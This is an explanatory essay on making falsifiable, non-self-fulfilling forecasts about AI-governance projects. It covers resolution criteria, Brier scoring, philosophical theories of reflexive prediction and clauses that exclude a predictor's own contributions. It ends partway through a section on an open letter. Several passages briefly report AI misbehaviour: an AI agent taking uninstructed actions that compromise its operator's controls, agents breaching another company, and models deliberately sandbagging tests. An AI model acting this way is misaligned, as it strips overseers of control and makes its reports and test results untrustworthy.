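# Making falsifiable predictions about AI-governance projects without making them self-fulfilling

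## Predictions about AI-governance projects and how they can settle themselves

An AI-governance project is organised work meant to change the rules, standards or institutions that govern artificial intelligence (AI), such as a bill, a technical standard, a treaty campaign or a company's safety policy. The people who run, fund or campaign for these projects often forecast how they will turn out. A person or organisation that makes such a forecast is its predictor. Unlike a weather forecaster, the predictor can often influence the result.

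California's SB 53 is a project that reached its goal when it became law in September 2025. It requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, but only 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of being killed or seriously hurt, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). The California Legislature's analysis lists three advocacy groups as the bill's source: Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project. Any of them could have published odds on the bill's passage while working to pass it.

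The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign that began at the United Nations General Assembly in the same month, is much further from success. Its organisers want governments to agree by the end of 2026 on AI uses and behaviours that no country will permit, with robust enforcement. *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still urging member states on 23 November 2026 to develop a framework for AI risks within a year. An enforceable agreement by 31 December looks very unlikely.

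Funders have a reason to make such forecasts, since they must decide which projects to pay for. At Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, staff who investigate a grant often write down predictions about it. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) gives the example of 70% confidence that a grantee will reach its first milestone within a year, and puts the usual number of predictions at three to eight per grant write-up. According to Coefficient Giving, the purpose is to test and refine the grantmakers' judgment.

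Accountability is another reason. The charity evaluator GiveWell has published forecasts on its grant pages since 2021, partly to be open about how its expectations hold up (*Internal forecasts*, 2017, updated 2024). The people who run a project also need forecasts for planning. If they think a new standard has a 70% chance of wide adoption, they might hire staff to support its users, but at 20% they would do better to rewrite it.

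### What makes a prediction falsifiable

A prediction is falsifiable if some possible event would show it to be wrong. Karl Popper made the idea famous as a mark of science, but in forecasting it depends mostly on how the prediction is written. A falsifiable forecast needs an event, a date, a source for checking whether the event happened, a rule for each possible result, and a probability. Its resolution criteria are the written rules for which events make it true or false, and the resolver is whoever applies them when the date comes.

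In its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, the forecasting platform Metaculus asks question writers to define their terms, think through borderline cases and say what happens if the chosen source stops publishing. It also recommends the Clairvoyance Test, which it credits to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a clairvoyant could look into the future and say definitively whether its criteria were met. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails because even someone who could see the future perfectly would still have to decide what "decline" means. A question about whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's yearly GDP rankings before 2050 does much better.

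Questions about AI governance can meet this standard too. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether the US federal government would enact substantive AI regulation before 1 January 2026. "Substantive" is vague, but the resolution criteria start with whether both chambers of Congress pass a bill before that date, which anyone can look up.

Forecasters tend to underrate the choice of source. On 9 November 2026, a group of governments and AI companies signed a declaration in Paris that commits them, among other things, to share information about serious AI incidents. The Dutch government's text, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts six countries and ten companies. It omits Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and includes Sakana AI, which is not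 on the Dutch list. The French presidency published the text under a different name, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). A prediction that at least eight governments would sign would be true according to the Dutch list and false according to the press count.

Naming a single source removes that problem but can create another. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* (Gil, 2021) describes a betting contract on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date, which required confirmation from the US Department of Defense. North Korea launched the missile, but the department declined to confirm the details. The contract resolved as "no", which was correct under its clear criteria but wrong on the question people cared about.

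### Scoring a forecast

The probability has to be judged separately, over many forecasts, because a single event cannot refute it. A predictor who gives an event a 70% chance may have been right about the odds even if the event doesn't happen.

One check is calibration. When a well-calibrated predictor gives events a 20% chance, roughly 20% of them happen. The Brier score rates each forecast separately, as the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not.

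If a predictor makes ten forecasts at 70% and seven come true, the calibration is perfect. The average Brier score is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50% every time.

If the same predictor brings about the three events that would otherwise have failed, all ten forecasts come true and the average score drops to 0.09, although the predictor knows no more about the world than before. Calibration looks worse, since events rated at 70% now happen every time, but the predictor can fix this by forecasting 100% next time and intervening again, for a perfect score of 0.

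### An institute and its template

In an invented example, a small institute writes an incident-reporting template for AI developers, a standard form on which a company records what its AI system did, when staff noticed and which safeguards failed. There is a real gap that such a form might fill. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident to include certain cases of unauthorised access to a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model (the database AGORA holds the text as *California SB 53* (2025)). US federal agencies published voluntary guidance with a different focus in October 2026. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and so compromises its operator's controls (Hoefer (2026), *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Such an incident counts even if nobody outside the company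 is affected.

These definitions don't cover some serious events. OpenAI agents breached the company Hugging Face in 2026, and California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026). An institute with a well-designed form could reasonably hope that others would use it.

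The institute publishes this prediction:

> By 31 December 2027, five AI developers will have adopted our incident-reporting template and ten policy documents will cite it. Probability: 70%.

This prediction has numbers, a date and a probability, which is more than most project plans contain, but even a clairvoyant who could watch every event of 2027 would be unable to say whether it comes true. It doesn't specify a source, it leaves "adopted", "AI developer" and "policy document" undefined, and it has no rule for mixed results. Suppose seven developers adopt the template and nine documents cite it. Read strictly, the prediction has failed, but the institute will probably describe it in its annual report as met in substance.

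The prediction also doesn't distinguish outputs from outcomes. An output is something the project produces, here the template, while an outcome is what others then do, such as a developer's decision to use it. Either could satisfy the second half of the prediction, because it counts a citation in the institute's own newsletter, which is another output, as well as a citation in a regulator's guidance, which is an outcome.

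### Three routes to a true prediction

If by October 2027 the institute counts only two developers as adopters and four citing documents, it still needs three more developers and six more documents in less than three months.

So the institute offers three start-ups $15,000 each to cover the cost of switching to the template, and all three accept, bringing the total to five developers. The three start-ups do use the template, but their adoption is mainly evidence that the institute had $45,000 to spend. It would be harder to judge adoptions that followed if the institute instead sent its director to spend a week with each company, because persuading developers is the institute's job. If every adoption it helped bring about were worthless as evidence, the project could never be shown to succeed. Gil does not think that forecasters often change the world to win, but he expects it more where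 the stakes are high and individuals are well placed to influence the result, and a project's staff are about as well placed as anyone can be.

A forecast can also influence its outcome by changing what people believe. One of the two early adopters had never spoken to the institute. Its compliance officer read the published forecast, reasoned that a form with five users would soon be the one regulators expect, and decided to adopt it early. Nobody had paid or lobbied her, and her decision made the forecast slightly more likely to come true. Philosophers call this a reflexive prediction, one whose publication changes the chance that it comes true. The strength of the effect depends on who reads the forecast. A 70% forecast in a funder's newsletter, for example, might bring in a second year of money and, with it, more adopters. Metaculus tells question writers to avoid harmful cases of this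 effect.

The six missing documents are the institute's own policy briefs. It publishes one every month, and since the spring each has mentioned the template in a footnote. Counting six of them brings the total to ten. These briefs are self-generated evidence, meaning evidence for the predicted event that the predictor wrote, paid for or was the only source of. A consultant's report that the institute commissioned would also be self-generated evidence, as would a news story based entirely on its press release.

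The prediction has come true, with a Brier score of 0.09. Without the paid adopters, the compliance officer's company and the institute's own briefs, one developer and four documents would remain.

The routes do different kinds of damage. The start-ups and the compliance officer's company use the template, so if it is good, their incident reports have improved, whatever their reason for switching. The six briefs changed nothing outside the institute. A rule that excludes the briefs is easy to write, because authorship and payment leave records, but a rule for the compliance officer is much harder, because she may not remember why she chose the template.

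### When the predictor is also the judge

If an institute is also the resolver, it can get the result it wants without spending money or changing what developers do. Suppose a developer copied two of the template's fourteen questions into its own form. The prediction doesn't specify whether that counts as adopting the template, so the institute can decide in December 2027, when it already knows which answer it needs.

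Many careful organisations judge their own forecasts. At Coefficient Giving, the person who makes a prediction typically also scores it, which the organisation lists as a caveat to its accuracy data. The State of AI Report team publishes forecasts each year and grades them the next. *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) contains nine, including one that an AI agent, after working for customers for a month, will fail at new tasks half as often as before, with the underlying model unchanged. The graders will have to decide what counts as a new task.

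Gil recounts a 2016 bet on whether a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly of a cultured animal product, for under $100, by the end of 2021. As the date approached, it was unclear what "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" meant. An arbiter had to settle the question and was not certain afterwards that the decision was right. A predictor with a reputation at stake would tend to decide such doubtful cases in their own favour, even without meaning to cheat. Some platforms therefore don't let people resolve questions they wrote.

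### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Publication can also make a forecast fail. Before 2000, experts warned that computers would misread the new date and essential systems would break down. Companies and governments repaired their software, and the worst failures did not happen.

AI governance produces many forecasts that can change their own outcomes, because much of the field consists of warnings. In its September brief, GovAI warned that future incidents could expose important safety failures without triggering any duty to report them, and it recommended that legislators extend mandatory reporting to near misses. If legislators follow this advice, the warning will look less accurate because they acted on it.

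A pessimistic forecast can fulfil itself, just as a hopeful one can. If the institute gave its own template a 10% chance of success, its funder might withdraw and its staff might leave, and the template would then fail. An effective warning instead helps prevent what it predicts. If the institute published an 80% forecast that no US state would require developers to report near misses by the end of 2027, an alarmed state senator might get an amendment passed that requires those reports. The institute would have helped bring about the law it wanted, but its forecast would receive a poor Brier score of 0.64.

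## What a prediction shows when the predictor helped it come true

The institute's prediction came true with the help of start-ups that took its money, a compliance officer who believed its forecast, and its own policy briefs. Sociologists and philosophers have argued since the 1940s about which such cases are "self-fulfilling". The definition matters in practice because a predictor who uses a narrow one will not think to write a rule for the cases it leaves out.

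### False beliefs that come true

The sociologist Merton (1948) coined the term in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, where he imagined a sound bank in 1932 whose depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent. They queue to withdraw their savings, the queue frightens other depositors, and the bank fails within two days. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false picture of a situation that leads people to behave in a way that makes the picture true. He called a prophecy that prevents what it predicts a "suicidal prophecy".

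Merton's main concern was racial discrimination. White trade unionists in the United States believed Black workers were strikebreakers, so they kept them out of their unions. After the First World War, thousands of these workers, shut out of other jobs, took the places of strikers, and the unionists treated this as proof that they had been right. Merton inferred that exclusion was the cause because Black strikebreaking virtually disappeared in industries where the unions had begun to admit Black members.

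His definition fits the template badly. The rumour about the bank was false when it started, because the bank was solvent, but the institute's forecast was about the future, and no fact at the time of publication made it false. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) discusses the same difficulty with police who attack an unruly crowd, which then fights back. It makes little sense to ask whether the crowd was "really" peaceful beforehand, so Biggs asks whether a different belief would have produced a different result. The compliance officer's decision passes this test if she would have chosen another form after a published forecast of 10%.

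Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved mistakenly think the belief merely reflected the facts it helped to create. British drivers keep left because they expect everyone else to, and they know that this is the only reason, so Biggs doesn't count the custom as a self-fulfilling prophecy. The compliance officer is in much the same position, since she chose the template because she expected others to choose it. A misunderstanding arises only later, if the institute tells its funder that her company adopted the template on its merits.

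### The Oedipus effect and Buck's four conditions

Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect" is a much broader idea, named after the Greek myth in which an oracle's prophecy helps bring about the events it foretells. *The Significance of Self-Fulfilling Science* (Lowe, 2018) quotes Popper's 1957 definition: "the influence of the prediction on the predicted event". The prediction need not start out false, and its influence can make the event more or less likely. The effect even includes the $15,000 payments to the start-ups if the institute made them to rescue its forecast, but not if it would have made them anyway to promote the template. Outsiders can rarely tell these motives apart, so Popper's definition would be hard to turn into a rule.

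Merton thought that self-fulfilling predictions occur only in human affairs, since forecasts of the return of Halley's comet do not change its orbit. Popper also believed for a time that the effect separated the social from the natural sciences, but he changed his mind because expectations play a role in biology too. The blog post *The self-fulfilling prophecy and the sciences of man* (2019) reproduces the passage of his autobiography that explains this. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) gives an example from physics. A physicist correctly works out that an asteroid will hit Earth in 100 days and that no existing technology can stop it, and an engineer who believes the prediction invents one that can. Whether someone who hears a prediction can affect the event matters more than the prediction's subject, and in AI governance someone usually can.

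The philosopher Roger Buck proposed a stricter definition in 1963. He used the example of an economist who forecasts a glut of wheat and a fall in its price. Farmers believe the forecast and plant less wheat, so the glut never comes. According to Harel, Buck calls a prediction reflexive only if it meets four conditions:

1. It would have come out differently, true instead of false or the reverse, if its publication status had been different (for example, if the predictor had kept it private).
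2. The people involved would not have held the beliefs that moved them without that status.
3. They believed the prediction and acted on it, or would have done so if they had heard it.
4. Something about its publication status, or the effects of that status, was abnormal, or at least came as a surprise to the predictor, to whoever calls the prediction reflexive, or to the people who hear it called so.

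The compliance officer's case meets conditions 1 to 3. She believed the published forecast and acted on it, and without her company the institute would have had four adopters and missed its target.

Condition 4 causes a problem when the predictor wants to influence people. Grünbaum (1963), in *Comments on Professor Roger Buck's Paper "Reflexive Predictions"*, praised the distinction between normal and abnormal conditions as perceptive and sound. It suits an economist who only wants to describe the wheat market and treats the farmers' reaction as a disturbance. But campaigning organisations publish forecasts partly to influence people. If the institute always announces its forecasts to win adopters, and everyone concerned knows it, nothing abnormal or surprising has happened and the prediction does not count as reflexive. Buck's definition would then excuse the institute because its influence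 was deliberate and well known.

The paid start-ups fall outside the definition for a different reason. Condition 3 requires people to act because they believe the prediction, but the institute paid the start-ups because it no longer believed the prediction would come true without help.

### From truth to probability

In 1973 George Romanos left belief out of the definition. He called a prediction reflexive if how someone formulates and disseminates it is a causal factor in its coming true or false. Mary Vetterling adopted most of this definition in 1976 but counted only dissemination. Their versions can include the paid start-ups, provided that publishing the forecast gave the institute a reputation to protect, because it might not have spent the $45,000 otherwise.

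Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, objects that Romanos requires publication to be sufficient for the result, which it rarely is when chance plays a part. In Kopec's example, Smith leads Jones by nine votes in a US presidential election, and the only undecided voters are ten people who will each toss a coin. Jones needs all ten of their votes to win, a chance of 1 in 1,024. An analyst then predicts on television that Jones will win, and 18 people who had not planned to vote turn out for Jones. Jones now leads by nine and will lose only if all ten coins favour Smith. The broadcast made Jones's victory almost certain but was not sufficient for it, so the prediction is not reflexive on Romanos's definition.

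Kopec calls a prediction strongly reflexive if spreading it is enough to turn it from false to true or from true to false, and weakly reflexive if spreading it is enough to change the probability of the predicted event.

The weak definition is the most useful for a predictor because it can be applied before the deadline. The institute only has to ask whether companies like the compliance officer's will read the forecast and become more inclined to adopt the template as a result. It doesn't have to know whether her company will be the decisive fifth adopter. But almost any governance forecast with readers will qualify to some degree, and nobody can directly observe the size of the change.

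Lowe thinks Romanos and Kopec both measure the wrong thing, because they ask only how publishing a prediction affects whether it is true or how likely it is to be true. His argument starts from experiments that Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames published in 1981. They tested the hypothesis that people contribute nothing to a shared good if they can benefit from it for free. Participants usually contributed 40% to 60% of their resources, but economics graduate students gave only about 20%. Researchers still disagree about whether economics makes people more selfish or attracts people who already are.

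Lowe then imagines a simpler experiment in which researchers tell only some participants about the prediction of zero contributions. Those participants give 20%, while the others give about 50%. The prediction is false for both groups, and telling people about it barely raises the chance that contributions will total exactly zero. The effect is therefore tiny by Kopec's measure, even though the informed participants give less than half as much as the others. Lowe would instead ask how much closer the world has moved to the description, a relation he calls "conformation", after the philosopher Helen Longino.

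He does not settle how to measure conformation in general, but it is easy to measure for a count of adopters. Suppose publishing the forecast had raised the number of adopters from one to four. The prediction of five would have failed with or without publication, with the same Brier score of 0.49. Recording only "true" or "false" would miss the three companies that publication brought in, so the number is worth recording too.

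### A paper that counts itself

Harel objects that the definitions given by Romanos, Vetterling and Kopec are too broad. He imagines a scholar who predicts how many papers will appear during some period in open scientometrics journals, which publish research about research without editing or peer review. The scholar publishes the prediction in one of these journals, and it comes true only because that paper counts towards the total, which would otherwise have been one short. If the total would have matched the prediction without the paper, publishing the paper would instead have made the prediction wrong by one.

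In the first version, publishing the prediction made it come true, so it is self-fulfilling under all three definitions. But nobody reacted to a belief, and the prediction would have come true even if nobody had read it.

In another of Harel's examples, a scientist predicts the number of newspaper reports about scientific articles. Editors cover the prediction because the scientist is well known or the topic is fashionable, and their reports bring the total up to the predicted number. Here other people do help make the prediction come true, but they have no opinion on whether it is right.

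Harel concludes that a definition should require people to believe the prediction and react to that belief. Buck's definition already requires this, so the examples aren't counterexamples to it. A defender of Romanos could reply that the scholar's prediction did make itself true. Harel also calls the older definitions inadequate for his purpose, not wrong.

Harel's own definition concerns theories. A theory is self-fulfilling if an earlier prediction from it was false, a later one is true, and people believed the later one and reacted in a way that was sufficient to make it true. Harel prefers to compare earlier and later predictions because scientists can check both against data, whereas they can only guess what would have happened without publication. This comparison is less useful to the institute, which has made only one prediction about one template. Even with a long series, someone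 would still have to judge whether people's reaction caused the change, which would involve some of the same guesswork.

Resolution criteria have to deal with both kinds of case, whichever deserves the name, and the two kinds need different remedies. The institute's six briefs work like the scholar's paper, since they raise the total just by existing. The remedy is not to count documents that the institute wrote. Secrecy would not help, because the briefs would cite the template even if nobody outside the institute had seen the forecast. Harel's example of the newspaper editors suggests a slightly wider rule. If a trade newsletter lists the year's AI forecasts and mentions the template only for that reason, it shouldn't count as a policy document that cites the template.

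No counting rule handles the compliance officer's case well. Excluding every developer whose staff had read the forecast would be almost impossible, and it would also exclude companies that read the forecast but chose the template because it was good. Her case needs a publication rule, which sets in advance who may see the forecast and when. For example, the institute could leave the forecast with a third party until after 31 December 2027. That would prevent her from reacting to it, but the public would have to wait to hold the institute to account.

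### How much a success should change anyone's mind

Kopec is mainly interested in how these effects change the evidence that a correct prediction provides. He describes an economist whose worthless theory predicts that a healthy bank will collapse. The economist publishes the prediction, customers rush to withdraw their money, and the bank collapses. The collapse is no evidence for the theory, because publishing the prediction would have ruined the bank whether the theory was true or false.

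Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how far this goes. Suppose a funder wants to know whether the template meets a real need among developers and starts with a probability of 50%. If it does, the funder thinks, the prediction has a 0.6 chance of success. If it doesn't, the chance is only 0.1. After a success, the probability that the template meets a real need is

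(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.30 / 0.35 ≈ 86%.

Now suppose that the institute can produce the citations itself and pay developers to adopt the template. Success becomes likely in either case, with a probability of 0.95 if the template meets a need and 0.8 if it doesn't. The same calculation gives

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.475 / 0.875 ≈ 54%.

Success now raises the funder's estimate by 4 percentage points instead of 36, because the likelihood ratio falls from 6 to about 1.2. This ratio is the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Kopec shows that the ratio is 1 for any strongly self-fulfilling prediction, so the success of such a prediction is no evidence for the hypothesis.

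A failed prediction is more informative when the institute can produce its own citations and pay for adopters. It lowers the funder's estimate from 50% to 20%, compared with about 31% in the original case. But the overall chance of failure is only 12.5%, down from 65% in the original case, so the funder will usually see a success and learn little from it.

How much the predictor's help affects the strength of the evidence also depends on the hypothesis. An adoption that followed a week of visits by the director is good evidence that the institute's staff can persuade developers to change their practices, but much weaker evidence that developers needed the template. An institute that reports a success should therefore say which claim the success is meant to support.

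### Influence that strengthens the evidence

Influence does not always weaken evidence. Kopec shows this with an election in which three voters, A, B and C, choose between candidates X and Y. An analyst's hypothesis is that A will vote for X, and the analyst predicts from this that X will win. If nobody hears the prediction, each voter tosses a coin. X then wins with probability 3/4 if A votes for X and 1/4 if A votes for Y, a likelihood ratio of 3. Kopec compares three ways in which the voters might react to an announcement over a loudspeaker:

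| Reaction to the announcement | Chance that X wins if A votes for X | Chance that X wins if A votes for Y | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No announcement | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3 |
| B votes for X regardless | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| B and C vote for X only if A votes for Y; otherwise they toss coins | 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 |
| B and C vote for X only if A does; otherwise they toss coins | 1 | 1/4 | 4 |

In all three cases the announcement makes a win for X more likely, but the win can become weaker evidence for the analyst's hypothesis, evidence against it, or stronger evidence for it.

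Suppose a funder reads the forecast and decides to subsidise adoption of the template, but only if early trials show that developers have little use for it. The chance of success might then be 0.6 for a useful template and 0.9 for a useless one, and success would lower the probability that the template meets a need from 50% to 40%. Suppose instead that the forecast prompts developers to test the template carefully, and that they adopt it only if it works. The chance of success might rise to 0.8 for a useful template and stay at 0.1 for a useless one, so success would raise the probability from 50% to 89%. The funder therefore needs to know both that publication helped and whether it would have helped a useless template as much as a useful one.

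### Whether the problem is minor

Kopec reports that when philosophers dropped the subject in the 1970s, the prevailing view was that reflexive predictions cause only minor or easily avoided problems. Buck, for example, relied on a theorem by the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani that, under certain conditions, a forecaster can publish a correct prediction by allowing for the public's reaction to it. Harel doubts that these conditions hold in many cases, but he sees no special difficulty in self-fulfilling predictions, because people's reactions can only help them come true.

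Kopec believes the problems may be significant and hard to avoid. The two sides are partly answering different questions, since Buck and Harel ask whether a forecaster can be right, while Kopec asks what anyone learns when the forecaster is right. For example, the economist who ruined the bank made an accurate prediction, but nobody learned anything about the theory from it.

If doctors withdraw treatment from a patient because a test predicts no recovery, the patient's death will seem to confirm the test even if the patient would have recovered with treatment. Mertens, King and colleagues, who study predictions about patients with brain injuries, argue that quality checks miss errors of this kind because the feedback always confirms the prediction. King and Mertens point out in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* (2023) that a history of accuracy seems to recommend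 a predictor even when nobody knows what explains the accuracy. A funder who looks only at how often an institute's predictions come true could miss the same kind of error.

Cejka (2022), in *Reflexivity of Predictions as a Statistical Bias*, takes a position between the two. He accepts Kopec's point that publication can change the value of the evidence, but treats this as an ordinary statistical bias that econometric methods can in principle remove. That may well be true with enough data. With forecasts for a hundred similar templates, some published and some kept private, a statistician could estimate how many adoptions publication adds and correct for them. The institute has only one template and one published forecast, so Kopec is closer to the truth about the compliance officer. The older view fits the six briefs better, since the institute could have excluded them with one sentence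 in its resolution criteria.

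## Excluding the predictor's own contributions

A clause such as "Documents that the institute wrote do not count" would exclude the six briefs, but the institute could get round it by paying a consultant to write the next one or asking a friendly professor to add her name. A better clause specifies whose contributions don't count, which acts it covers, when a tie to the predictor matters, and what happens to joint work.

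Without such a clause, an outside forecaster would learn more from the institute's publication plans than from studying AI developers and regulators. The guide *Best practices for question writing* calls this a trivial pathway, meaning that the result depends mostly on something unrelated to what the question was meant to be about. One of its examples is a question about how efficiently the best AI player of the video game Dota 2 would learn by 2020. The answer depended largely on whether OpenAI decided to build a new player.

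### Naming the people

The excluded party, whose acts do not count towards the result, is the predictor and everyone with a named tie to the predictor. The clause has to name the ties because a phrase like "people close to the institute" leaves the resolver to decide who is close. Metaculus bars specific groups from its forecasting competitions, including its own employees and those of its partners and affiliates, some contractors, and the immediate families and households of these people. Its list governs who may enter, not whose acts count, but a predictor can name ties in the same way.

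For the template, the exclusion list should include the institute's staff, board, grantees, and contractors, as well as its funders, who want their money to look well spent. It should also include the outside experts who co-wrote the template. Relatives matter in a contest with prize money, but the institute can probably leave them off the list.

If a funder is part of a government, the clause should exclude only the office that awarded the grant. Suppose a government department gives the institute a small grant, and a regulator in the same government later cites the template in official guidance. The institute hoped for this result, but it would not count if the clause treated the whole government as a funder.

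The exclusion list also needs a limit. If one large grantmaker supports both the institute and most of the think tanks that write about AI incidents, excluding everyone with a tie to a funder could leave almost nobody. A simple limit is to exclude only people and organisations with a direct tie to the institute. The funder's other grantees would still count, unless the funder paid them for the document in question.

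### Naming the acts

Listing the people whose actions don't count is not enough, because an excluded person can pay someone else to act. Gil repeats a story about a betting market on how often the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in a given week. The market compared his tweet totals at the start and end of the week, so deletions lowered the result. Someone tipped him a couple of hundred dollars during a live stream and offered more if he deleted tweets. He deleted a lot, and several people made over $10,000. A rule against bettors changing the count themselves would not have prevented this, because Soulja Boy made the deletions.

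The institute's exclusion clause should therefore cover adoptions it pays for as well as documents it writes. The three paid start-ups would then no longer count as adopters, even though none of them belongs to the institute. The clause should also say that the institute's own signature on a joint statement citing the template doesn't make the statement evidence of outside support.

The clause can also exclude documents that first appear on an excluded party's website or in its publications, whoever wrote them. Hosting is easy to overlook, but an institute that runs a workshop and posts the participants' papers on its website could produce ten citing documents in an afternoon. Guidance that a regulator announces at the institute's conference would still count, because it is the regulator's own work.

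### Fixing the date

Ties can change during a prediction, so the clause must specify the date on which the resolver judges them. If the clause uses the day the institute publishes its forecast, the institute can sign up new grantees the following week and count everything they write. If the clause uses the deadline, the institute can end a grant in November 2027 so that the grantee looks independent in December. Using the deadline would also exclude a March citation of the template by an academic who had no tie to the institute then but took a job there in October.

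A party should be excluded if the institute was funding it on the day it acted or at any time in the previous year. A think tank whose grant ended in November 2026 would still be excluded when it published a brief in February 2027. Money that the institute has promised but not yet paid should count too, since otherwise the institute could avoid the exclusion by delaying payment until January 2028.

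Put together, the clause might read:

The excluded parties are the institute, its staff, board members, funders, grantees and contractors, and the co-authors of the template. A document does not count if any of them wrote, signed or paid for it, or was the first to publish it. A developer does not count if any of them paid it to adopt the template. The resolver includes any tie that existed on the day of the document or adoption, or in the previous twelve months. A promise of payment counts as payment.

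As written, the clause excludes a document even if only one of its authors has a tie to the institute.

### Ten documents under three clauses

Suppose the ten citing documents had more varied authorship than in the original story. The institute wrote four of them, its grantees wrote two, its staff wrote one jointly with university researchers, and people with no tie to it wrote the other three.

A narrow clause excludes only documents the institute wrote alone. A middle clause also excludes those its grantees wrote. A wide clause, like the one above, excludes every document with at least one author from the excluded party.

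| Who wrote the documents | All documents | Narrow clause | Middle clause | Wide clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The institute alone | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Its grantees | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Its staff and university researchers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| People with no tie | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **10** | **6** | **4** | **3** |

The target of ten documents cannot be met under any of the three clauses, so the institute should lower the target when it adds the clause. It should also choose both before the forecast begins. With a target of five, this half of the prediction would be true under the narrow clause but false under the other two, so an institute that could choose its clause in December 2027 could decide the result.

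The narrow clause is easy to apply, since the resolver only has to look at the title page, but it is easy to game. If the institute had paid its grantees to publish the same four briefs under their own names, the narrow count would have been ten. The middle clause prevents that, but the institute could still raise the middle count from four to eight by adding one outside co-author to each brief, which would make all four joint documents.

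The wide clause prevents both tricks but takes much more effort to apply. If each of the ten documents has four authors, and the resolver checks every author for six kinds of tie, that makes 240 checks. According to Metaculus' *Question writing*, unless a question is important enough, the platform rejects it if its administrators would need more than about 15 minutes to resolve it, which would allow less than four seconds per check.

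The institute can do most of the work of identifying its own contributions by publishing a list of its staff, board, funders, grantees, contractors and co-authors with the forecast, and updating it whenever a tie begins or ends. The resolver would then compare the authors' names with the list. Leaving someone off would be a false statement that others could discover, which is riskier for the institute than exploiting a vague clause.

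### Joint work

The wide clause excludes all joint work, which is the simplest way to treat it. The main way to cheat is to hide the collaboration. For example, an institute employee could draft most of a university's report and ask the university not to mention it.

Total exclusion can also help a predictor who wants a low count. If the institute had given the template only a 10% chance of success, it could protect that forecast by offering one of its staff as a co-author to every outside group that was about to cite the template. Each accepted offer would remove a document from the count. Exclusion also discards useful evidence from very large collaborations. A government report with ninety authors, only one of whom works for the institute, is still good evidence that other people find the template useful.

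Another approach is to count joint work by its share of outside authors. If two of the institute's staff and three university researchers wrote the joint document, it would count as three-fifths, for a total of 3.6. The institute could inflate this seemingly fair count by adding seven honorary outside authors, which would raise the document's value to 0.83, or by writing dozens of joint documents that each add a fraction. Many government documents list no authors, so the resolver could not calculate a share. A fixed value of one half for all joint work would avoid the arithmetic, but a minister's report with one paragraph from the institute would count the same as a brief the institute wrote almost entirely.

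The clause could instead count joint work only if an outsider led it. The total would then be four if the university researchers led the joint document and three if the institute did. But it can be hard to tell who led a document, because the institute could recruit a well-known professor as nominal leader, and some fields list authors alphabetically. A better test is whether the outsider could have published the document without the institute's consent. Guidance that a regulator issues itself after taking the institute's suggestions would clearly count, but a report that the institute and another organisation control equally would not.

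Tight criteria can still miss the purpose of a question, as they did in the contract on the North Korean missile. Gil suggests that a trusted arbiter with some discretion may do better when this seems likely. No rule is perfect, but total exclusion is the most practical one for the template because policy documents take little effort to produce or arrange.

The rule that an outsider must lead works better for laws and treaties, because it is usually clear who had the authority to pass or sign them.

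### Exclusions on forecasting platforms

Forecasting platforms more often restrict who can forecast than which actions can count towards the outcome. Under Manifold's *Guidance for running a market*, questions that only the creator or close friends can settle, such as "Will I eat pizza tonight?", count towards the site's rankings only if the creator doesn't bet, gives friends no inside advantage and says in advance what evidence will settle them. The creator of one Manifold question, *Is Polymarket more accurate than Manifold at p<0.05?*, planned to run the deciding statistical test personally and promised, "I won't trade in this market." Not trading removes a motive to cheat, but the creator's own test still decides the result.

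Some questions exclude certain acts. repliCATS, a University of Melbourne project on the reliability of research, asks for the probability that a replication "conducted by an independent researcher" would agree with the original paper. A replication by the original authors would not count. The wording is sensible, but it doesn't specify whether a former student or co-author is independent.

A longer example is *Will a Western frontier AI lab confirm an instance of unprompted strategic sandbagging*, a question from 2026. Sandbagging means that an AI model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. The question excludes cases in which the model was "explicitly prompted or instructed by the evaluator" to underperform. This is close to what the institute needs, because a lab could otherwise produce the event by telling its model to underperform. A second question in the same document, about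 methods for detecting deception, requires a publication by researchers "affiliated" with one of five AI companies, but doesn't specify whether one such researcher among ten authors is enough.

### A hard case: Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of several leading AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They want the ability to slow down if necessary, not an immediate pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, 2026). An early version has 1,171 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

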